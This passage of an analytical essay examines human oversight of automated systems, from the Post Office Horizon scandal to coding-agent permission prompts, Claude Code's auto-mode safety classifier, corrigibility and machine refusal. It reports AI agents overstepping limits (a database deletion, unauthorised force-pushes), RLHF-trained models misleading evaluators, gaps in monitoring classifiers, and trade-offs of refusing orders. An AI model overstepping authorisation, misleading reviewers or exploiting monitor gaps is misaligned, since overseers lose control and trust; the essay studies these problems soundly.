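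Sub-postmasters also could not see changes that other people made to their accounts. Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions, and an inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Before 2009, Fujitsu kept no logs of what its most powerful users did, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. One role let staff do almost anything. They used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, and the court heard very little about why.

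Remote changes may not have caused most of the shortfalls. Fraser found that remote access had affected branch accounts on some occasions, but the records were too poor to show how many. Remote access matters mainly because it removes an argument for blaming the branch. An unexplained loss points to someone in the branch only if outsiders can't change the accounts without leaving a trace.

Patterns across branches were even harder to see. In May 2000, a branch's discrepancy of £6,343.07 inexplicably doubled to £12,686.14. Similar doublings, with various causes, occurred over the next 18 years, including three in one week of 2018. Each sub-postmaster saw only their own case. The Post Office and Fujitsu had records of many of these cases, but the Post Office still described them in court as individual instances of individual problems.

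A sub-postmaster who suspected an error could not record a dispute in Horizon. The system had no button for it, and a Fujitsu witness said this was deliberate.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English law increased the harm caused by people's limited view of what Horizon was doing. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, with effect from 2000, the year Horizon arrived in branches. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

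The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt the machine, and a defendant who can inspect the machine can rebut the presumption. A sub-postmaster needed Fujitsu's error records to do so, and might not have known they existed.

The presumption can also mislead when a machine is reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that in 10,000 monthly accounts, theft and human error cause eight shortfalls and bugs cause two. The software would be right 99.98% of the time, but it would have caused two of the ten shortfalls that could come before a court. The system's overall reliability is therefore weak evidence of who is to blame for a particular loss.

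The 2019 trial did not decide who at the Post Office knew about the faults. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded in the first volume of its report (2025) that some employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

### Judging a program in ten minutes

Better access to records would have only partly helped the sub-postmasters. The expert witnesses agreed that sub-postmasters would have found some causes difficult or impossible to identify because they knew so little about the systems behind the counter. A programmer reviewing a short program, by contrast, can see all of it on the screen but has difficulty telling whether it is right.

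In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge whether programs are correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The programs came from a small language model, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for outputs people approve of or probably would.

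| Programming task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all programs that people misjudged | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of incorrect programs that people accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, human approval of the model's programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while their correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model better at convincing people but not better at programming. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

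The training reward makes that last result less surprising. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, with no added reward for passing harder ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code for these experiments and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to this kind of failure. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But the increases in the table are now weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, particularly for models much larger than those in the study.

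The results in the "before" column don't depend on the disputed training. Ten fairly competent people, who had a financial incentive to be right and could run the code, accepted about three in ten of the wrong programs. However, they had only ten minutes, and the problems were hard puzzles they had not chosen. A professional who knows the code base might do much better with enough time.

### More changes than reviewers can read

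Professional reviewers now have less time for each change. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it is merged into the program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

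The company reached the target after ten months. By then, total pull requests were 3.1 times their level in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
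| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company now handles about 310 pull requests for every 100 it handled before. About 99 of those 310 get no human review, compared with 11 of the earlier 100. The median reviewer still comments on about three pull requests a month, but approves about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may therefore have a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, though approving a change without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read it.

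The extra volume had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may never have caught many bugs, automated review may have replaced it successfully, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss incidents, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

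Reviewers at this company gave AI-written code at least as much attention as code by people. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-authored ones were as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for 224 organisations that develop AI. Their AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those without traceable AI use.

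In open-source projects, many AI-written changes have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found none for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. The paper acknowledges that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes that people wrote with AI and found that 79% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. That is worrying because these contributors are probably the least likely to notice when an AI model has misunderstood the project.

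None of the review figures from these four studies shows whether reviewers reached the right verdict.

### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens to people who monitor usually reliable machines in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

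One of the operator's tasks is watching for failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator who has seen a system work well for a long time also tends to check it less. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

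The other task is taking over when the machine fails. This requires skill, and people lose skills they don't practise. The first operators of an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their successors might never have done so. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

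If a computer decides faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria, an operator asked to judge its decisions can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Approving commands one at a time

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command. Users must respond to a prompt every few minutes or seconds, which keeps them busier than Bainbridge's operators, but clicking can become as automatic as copying a number into a log.

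Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and describes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence of how carefully someone reviews commands, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Two people who each reject 30 commands in 1,000 have the same approval rate, 97%, even if one reads everything and the other rejects at random. The first rejects the dangerous command along with 29 that are safe but unhelpful. The second has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

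To test how well people detect dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but so might differences between testers, since one who approves everything without reading will reach 50 prompts sooner.

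Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous prompt arrives every ten days on average. If the developer catches 13.6% of them, one gets through about every 12 days (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.864) = 11.6). At the early-session catch rate of 17%, one still gets through about every 12 days, and at 5%, every 10.5 days. Declining attention therefore makes only a small difference in this example. Shorter sessions would not remove most of the risk, because testers missed 83% of dangerous prompts even when they were fairly fresh.

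The experiment can't show why the testers missed so many. Some may not have read the prompt, and others may have read it without understanding what the command would do. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and was announcing a change that removes most of the prompts. According to the same post, customers on its team and enterprise plans who use the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The result shows a large enough effect that this interest is unlikely to explain all of it, but an independent test with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

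### Where people do push back

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgment. Plans also come up less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted without knowing shell syntax.

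Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because the plan is dangerous, so the 39% and the 3% don't measure the same ability. Still, the higher figure shows that people who click through prompts care about some of what the agent does.

Reviewing a plan can miss actions that an agent chooses only when it runs into a problem. The PocketOS agent reportedly decided on the deletion in the middle of a routine task, so a plan that the founder approved at the start would probably not have mentioned it.

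Experienced users seem to change how they monitor agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

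These users may have learned which steps need watching, and replaced a routine check with one they make when something looks wrong. But some of the extra interruptions may just be replacing rejections, because someone who approves each command can stop the agent by rejecting one, while someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. The interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the users stopped, for the same reason that the approval rate doesn't.

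Agents also start some of these exchanges. Anthropic reports that, compared with simple tasks, users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex ones, while Claude checks in with users about twice as often. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the agents in UnderSpecBench were hardly more likely to ask when a mistake could do more damage.

### Stopping the software in time

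A person monitoring software may be paying attention, see a fault and understand it, and still be too late. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The pilots at Warsaw knew almost at once that the aircraft wasn't slowing, but had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

According to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI, Anthropic's autonomy study found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. An agent can run several commands in that time, and to stop one, a user has to read it, work out what it will do and interrupt before it finishes. A user who steps away for a few minutes will usually return after the turn has ended.

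An approval prompt removes this time pressure by making the agent wait, but it takes more of the user's attention because the agent stops for harmless commands as well. Turning the prompts off requires less attention but brings the time pressure back, so a user who wants to watch only the important steps has to recognise them while the agent is running.

How much time a person needs also depends on whether they can undo the action. Version control keeps earlier copies of a file, so a developer can find a bad edit the next morning and reverse it. For this reason, Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. A developer can't count on recovering a deleted database unless there is a backup somewhere the agent can't reach.

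Evidence can also expire before anyone looks at it. Horizon at first kept transaction logs available to sub-postmasters for 42 days. A sub-postmaster who found a shortfall at the end of a 35-day trading period had a week before the period's earliest transactions started to disappear. Horizon later kept the logs available for 60 days, which was still short for someone trying to explain losses over several periods.

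### A program as the monitor

A second program can watch the first without getting tired. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a language model called a classifier decides in the user's place whether to allow or block an action. According to Anthropic, reading files and editing the project go through unchecked. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go first to a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again with more reasoning before deciding. A blocked agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

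In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

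The classifier blocked 937 commands, and keeping a person as a second check on every command would have caught only six more. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, so the two did not fail independently.

A person with limited attention could do better by checking only what the classifier blocks. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches 83% of those, as it did in a separate test on real cases. In 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would face about 480 decisions instead of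 100,000, and roughly one in six would be about a dangerous action. The reviewer would not see the 17 dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode included actions that could cause severe harm and that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work, and because another AI model judged how severe the harm was.

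Anthropic's classifier can check commands faster and more consistently than a person, and it can check every command before it runs. But it has only part of the relevant information. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the content the agent reads, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

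The classifier's rules are incomplete too. The default rules block more than 20 kinds of action, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, with exceptions for harmless cases. People can add rules as they find gaps, but a fix may have side effects. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research. On a new set of attacks, the strengthened version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

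Some gaps are harder to close by adding rules. The 83% catch rate comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may tell an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent may decide to force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code. A rule can forbid force-pushing unless the user has authorised it, but the classifier still has to decide whether "clean up the PR" counts as authorisation, using only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It still recommends that people review high-stakes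 changes to live systems themselves.

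## What it means to obey an incomplete instruction

When a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" and it force-pushes, it is hard to say whether the agent obeyed, partly because people use "obey" in at least four senses. An agent can follow the words of an order, follow the intent behind them, or defer by leaving the decision to the person. It can also accept correction, which means letting people stop it, change it or shut it down, whatever it is doing. AI researchers call this last property corrigibility.

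For most orders, a program that obeys in one of the four senses obeys in all of them. If a clerk tells the payroll program to print a report and it does, it has obeyed her in every sense. In harder cases, a program can obey in some senses but not others.

### A work-to-rule, a guide dog and a child

In a work-to-rule, factory workers put pressure on their employer by following the rule book exactly. The book requires them to inspect every guard before starting a machine, so a worker who used to glance at the guards now inspects each one, and output falls. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) treats the tactic as evidence that production depends on informal practices that no rule book contains. The workers defeat the intent of the rules while following their wording. They may even defer more than usual, by asking the foreman about everything the book doesn't cover. They also accept his corrections,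 but he would need to make hundreds a day to get the factory back to normal.

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to go forward when a car is coming. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot version, in which the light is green for the blind owner but a driver is running the red. The dog disobeys the command but follows its intent, since the owner wants to reach the other side alive. Deferring to the owner would be little use, because the owner can't see the car. The dog can still be fully open to correction, because it can refuse to move and still let its owner take off the harness or send it back to the trainers. A dog that fought to keep the harness on would be disobedient in a more worrying way.

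In the third case, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) says that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Taken literally, pressing the button is an order whoever presses it, though the child may have had no intent at all. Deference and correction both depend on whom the car should answer to. Giving control to anyone who presses the button makes the car very easy to correct, but dangerous with a child in it. The car could first judge whether the person is fit to drive, which would stop the child from taking over, but it might one day misjudge the owner and refuse her control too.

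Even accepting correction takes some judgment, because the system has to identify who is entitled to correct it. The car does this using a sensor and an assumption about what the sensor shows, much as the aircraft at Warsaw did to determine whether it had landed.

Under the four senses, an agent that breaks an unstated rule has not disobeyed the words of the instruction, but it has failed to follow the intent.

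### The argument from open cases

People sometimes assume that a machine could simply do as they tell it and add nothing of its own. With an incomplete instruction it can't, for a fairly simple reason:

1. The instruction leaves some cases open.
2. In an open case, it permits several actions and selects none of them.
3. The system still does something, even if it only stands still.
4. So something other than the instruction determines what it does.

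"Pay everyone on the 25th" permits paying the woman who left on 10 September £3,000, £1,000 or £1,091. The program paid her £3,000, perhaps because a programmer had written a loop that pays every name on the staff list. An AI agent's choice may depend on the model's training or its harness. In UnderSpecBench, some agents acted far more often than others on the same vague instructions, so the difference can't come from the instructions.

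This conclusion doesn't imply that the machine has a will, that the result will be bad, or that people can't influence it. For example, a human programmer chose the loop, even though the office didn't.

If the office added a catch-all clause, such as "in any case not covered above, pay nothing and report it", the instruction would specify an action for every case, which seems to make the first premise false, but it would be no closer to what the office intended. The program would still have to classify a case as not covered before applying the clause, and "everyone" arguably covers the woman who left. Where the clause did apply, it would require the same action for an employee who has died, one on furlough and one whose bank details contain a typing error.

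Another reply is that an order includes whatever the speaker obviously meant, so far fewer cases are open than a literal reading suggests. This is true of ordinary speech, and it explains why the worker with the boxes walks around the vase. But the system has to infer what the speaker meant, and the order doesn't supply the method for doing so. If the office has never thought about the difference between calendar days and working days, there is no intent on that point to infer.

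### Stopping or asking

A more practical objection is that the system needn't fill the gap, because it can stop or ask.

Stopping is often a good default, but it can also cause harm. If a payroll program halts on 24 December over four disputed hours of overtime, nobody in the office gets paid before Christmas. A robot guide dog can stop safely at the kerb, but not halfway across the road. Stopping works best for machines with a safe resting state, such as a factory arm that isn't holding anything, and engineers can sometimes design a machine to have one.

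Asking is usually better than stopping, since the person then makes the decision. But the system still has to choose which questions to ask. A reasonable rule would be to ask when

pL > c

where p is the chance that the system would guess wrong, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of interrupting the person. Say an interruption costs £2 of a clerk's time. If the program has an even chance of listing two Smiths in the wrong order, and the mistake would cost 50p to put right, the expected loss is 25p and it should just guess. If it has a 5% chance of reporting a wrong payment date that would cost an employee £400, the expected loss is £20 and it should ask.

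The instruction "Pay everyone on the 25th" doesn't include any of these three numbers, so the system has to get them from somewhere else. The agents in UnderSpecBench behaved as though they had only part of the rule. They asked more often when p was higher, but hardly more often when L was higher.

The cost per question also rises with the number of questions. If 2% of 5,000 payslips contain an open case, the program has 100 questions to ask. A clerk who can think properly about 20 in a day will answer most of the rest without thinking, as many users seem to do with permission prompts. The hundredth question then costs more than £2, because it makes the other answers worse.

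Still, asking changes what the argument shows. A system that never asks fills every gap itself, but one that asks well has much less discretion. It leaves most of the important gaps to a person and keeps only the choice of which ones to raise.

### Wiener and Samuel

Two pioneers of computing had a version of this dispute in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene. He pointed to IBM's checkers (draughts) programs, which used the record of past games to change how they evaluated a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer.

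Wiener worried mainly about time. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished its task by then. A driver who reacts too slowly may likewise hit a wall before he can stop. A working off switch isn't enough, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand because he gets no signals about the position of his body. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

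He concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied that September. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he objects that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules.

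Wiener's and Samuel's views were closer than this suggests. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay that Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask, not what people ought to ask. Samuel could have accepted that machines would do what people ask, but he found this reassuring and Wiener did not.

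Samuel was right that none of this requires a will. When an instruction leaves a case open, a line of code or a pattern in training data may settle it, and both come from people. But Samuel was too quick to infer that people intended whatever they put into the machine. He wrote the rules by which his program learned, but he did not choose the moves that beat him, or he would have seen them coming. The gap between what people put in and what they intended is wider with a language model, because no programmer has read most of the text it learned from. Samuel also claimed that a machine can't act until it has instructions on how to proceed, but in a case its instructions leave open, it still acts on whatever its code or training supplies.

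Wiener's points about time and information have held up well. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and sub-postmasters could not see what Horizon had done to their accounts. His advice to be sure of the purpose is harder to follow, because nobody can check an instruction against cases they haven't thought of. His argument better supports keeping a machine's actions reversible, or slow enough to interrupt.

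Wiener also claimed that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together", citing clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. He has a point about following instructions literally, since filling their gaps well takes judgment that the words don't contain. But he didn't show that an intelligent machine would refuse correction. The slaves had interests of their own, and the fact that instructions leave some cases open doesn't imply that a machine would have any.

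Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and his concern about automation almost paranoid. Two decades without a disaster were fair evidence about the computers of that time, but they are much weaker evidence about faster machines that act on their own. Samuel himself remarks that Wiener had failed to foresee how fast and complex computers would become.

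### How employers and courts handle the gap

Employers deal with many open cases by settling in advance who will decide. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Herbert Simon (1951) asked why people sign employment contracts, which leave most of the work unspecified, instead of selling a particular service. In his model, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow any order within a certain area without judging its merits. He may refuse orders outside that area.

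A small example shows what both sides gain. Each morning, either the filing or the telephones will be urgent, with equal probability. A clerk who does the urgent job is worth £120 to the office that day, and one who does the other job is worth £80. A contract that fixes the job in advance is therefore worth £100 a day on average, while one that lets the employer choose each morning is worth £120. If the clerk doesn't mind which job he does, he needs no extra pay and the full £20 is a gain. If he hates the telephones, he will want more money or an agreement that leaves them out.

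Simon's worker therefore obeys by deferring to the employer, within limits that protect the worker. An AI agent's permissions set similar limits, but to protect the user and everyone else the agent could affect. Deferring works only while the employer is there to give the next order.

The law of agency covers cases where the person giving the instruction is elsewhere. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant in England had written to his agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. He refused it because he had meant a single cargo close to 500 tons. The House of Lords found for the agents because the order had two reasonable readings and they had honestly acted on one. The merchant had written the ambiguous order, so he had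 to bear the loss.

A letter to Mauritius took weeks. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal added that, with modern communications, an agent who can see an ambiguity may well need to ask about it if there is time. Faster communication had lowered c in the rule above.

American law takes a similar approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary, gives agents authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words and objectives. This is close to following the principal's intent, but the agent's reading must be reasonable as well as sincere, and the agent must follow a clear, lawful instruction even if they think it unwise.

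In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972), the Court of Appeal held that railway workers who worked to rule had broken their contracts, even though they had followed the wording of their instructions. One judge reasoned that employees must not obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the business.

Human agents know that a court may later judge how they interpreted an instruction and order them to pay damages. A program doesn't know this and has no money to pay damages, so it has to be designed to interpret instructions reasonably. If it interprets one unreasonably, the user, the supplier or whoever was harmed bears the loss.

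### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide doesn't always make the decision in practice. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who has formal authority, meaning the right to choose a project, and a subordinate who may know more about the options. At least one option is so bad that nobody would choose at random. If the superior doesn't know which project is best, she therefore approves the subordinate's recommendation, provided their interests are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice.

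Let E be the chance that an office manager finds the best solution to a payroll problem by herself, and e the chance that her payroll specialist finds one he likes. Her best solution is worth B to her. There is a chance α that the specialist's favourite is equally good for her, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Her expected benefit, before the cost of her time, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If B is £100, α is 0.9, E is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the manager decides from her own knowledge in 20% of cases. In 64% (80% of the other 80%), she approves what the specialist recommends, and in the remaining 16% neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her expected benefit is £20 + £57.60 = £77.60. Although she has the final word every time, the specialist effectively makes nearly two thirds of the decisions.

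Now the manager works harder, and E rises to 0.5. If the specialist's effort stayed the same, her expected benefit would be £86. But his findings now matter in only half the cases, so he has less reason to look. If e falls to 0.5, her expected benefit is £50 + £22.50 = £72.50, less than before she made the extra effort. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior may do better by supervising less, or by giving up formal authority.

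That last result probably doesn't carry over to software, since a payroll program has no motivation that monitoring could weaken, but the split between formal and real authority does. A user who approves 97% of an agent's commands has formal authority over all of them, but if she doesn't understand them, the agent has the real authority.

Whether she should approve without checking depends on α and on how much a bad recommendation costs. In the example, a bad recommendation is worth nothing, so approving without checking is worth £90 on average. If a bad one did £1,000 of damage, she would lose £10 on average (£90 − £100) and should refuse anything she couldn't check. A manager can estimate α for a specialist she has worked with for years, but it is harder to estimate for an agent that has just received a new kind of task.

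### The rules that AI developers publish

Companies that build AI models now publish rules for cases that instructions leave open. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, discusses the risk that a model misunderstands a task, for example by deleting all the files when asked to clean up a computer desktop. The model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also keep to a scope agreed with the user, according to a section on autonomy.

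OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. When instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users conflict, a chain of command determines which one applies.

The Model Spec's guidance resembles the rule for asking. An action that depends heavily on an assumption has a high p, and one with large side effects has a high L. But "as appropriate" doesn't set the threshold, so the argument from open cases applies here too. Written rules can bring a model's choices closer to what people would approve, but training still has to supply what the rules leave out.

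Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the four senses differently. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards. The constitution is stricter about correction. Claude may refuse a task and say why, like a conscientious objector, but it should not use lies, sabotage or escape to resist legitimate human oversight, including being shut down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it. A model's confidence in its own judgment is therefore poor evidence that it should overrule the people correcting it.

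Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. If a developer finds that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, the model may be misjudging where that scope ends, which a clearer instruction could help with. Or it may represent the limit correctly and exceed it anyway, which no wording would fix.

### Machines that refuse

The guide dog example suggests that a good machine must sometimes refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues argue for this in general, because orders can come from human error, malice or an incomplete view of the situation. They don't want machines to question every order, because that would be slow. When a machine refuses, they want it to give reasons that the user can examine, and in many cases they want the user to be able to insist.

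| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The robot's battery is flat | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon wants a risky approach | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings | Other workers are near an industrial robot | No |
| Danger to the machine | A passenger asks a robot taxi to go off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn | Yes |
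| Inefficient | Another robot is due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

A user who overrides a refusal must show that they have the authority to do so, and must accept liability for what follows. If the objection is legal or ethical, the machine and the user must also have a structured dialogue about it first.

This position paper reports no experiment, and some of its verdicts conflict. Slavkovik and colleagues put the robot guide dog among the cases where the human should have no choice, but they also let users override refusals that protect only the user. One way to reconcile these is to consider what the user knows, since the surgeon understands and accepts the risk but the blind owner doesn't know about the car.

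Ethical objections raise a similar problem. Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides that endanger nearby workers, because those workers can't consent to the risk. But one of their examples of an ethical refusal is an assistant that won't send phishing emails, and their table lets the user override that refusal even though the recipients can't consent either. Accepting liability doesn't protect the victims, particularly if nobody can trace the sender.

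The first argument against letting a machine judge instructions is that it may be wrong. The lock on the spoilers and reversers was a sensible rule, but in the landing at Warsaw the systems applied it to an aircraft that was already on the runway, and the pilots could not override it.

Mistaken refusals can also outnumber justified ones, even if the machine is accurate. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and the machine refuses 95% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 orders, it makes 95 justified refusals and 999 mistaken ones, so fewer than one refusal in eleven is right. If users can override refusals, they will soon do so by habit, and they may override the justified ones as well. If they can't, 999 harmless orders are not carried out. That might be acceptable if the justified refusals prevent 95 deaths, but not if they prevent 95 misfiled documents.

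Milli and colleagues favour machines that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, since a blindly obedient machine can do no better than the person giving the orders. But they warn that a machine's model of what people want will almost certainly contain errors. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, orders that serve that concern will look like mistakes, and the machine will obey less often than it should. They therefore want machines to err on the side of obedience for now.

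Refusing an order and resisting correction carry different risks. If an assistant wrongly declines to send an email, the user can send it herself, and the developer can later fix the assistant. If the assistant also prevented the developer from fixing it, the error would be permanent. This is a good reason to give assistants some freedom to refuse but much less to resist correction, as Anthropic's constitution does.

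The distinction helps less with the self-driving car, where the order is an attempt to take control. If the car refuses, it keeps driving, unlike the guide dog, which stands still. Its designers have to decide in advance who it must let take over, and what it should do when it can't tell who is at the wheel.

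## A model of when a machine should follow a fallible order

The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* gives the example of a forgetful owner who tells her robot to wash the dirty clothes when they have just come out of the washer. The owner is entitled to give the order and obeying it would do little harm, but she would be better off if the robot left the clothes alone. Whether robots should disobey orders they judge to be mistaken depends on how often people give wrong orders and how often robots misjudge them. Milli and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off.

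### The person, the machine and the order

In the model, a person and a machine work through a series of tasks. In each task the person orders one of several actions, and the machine then carries out that action or a different one. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what she values, so the machine has to infer it from her orders.

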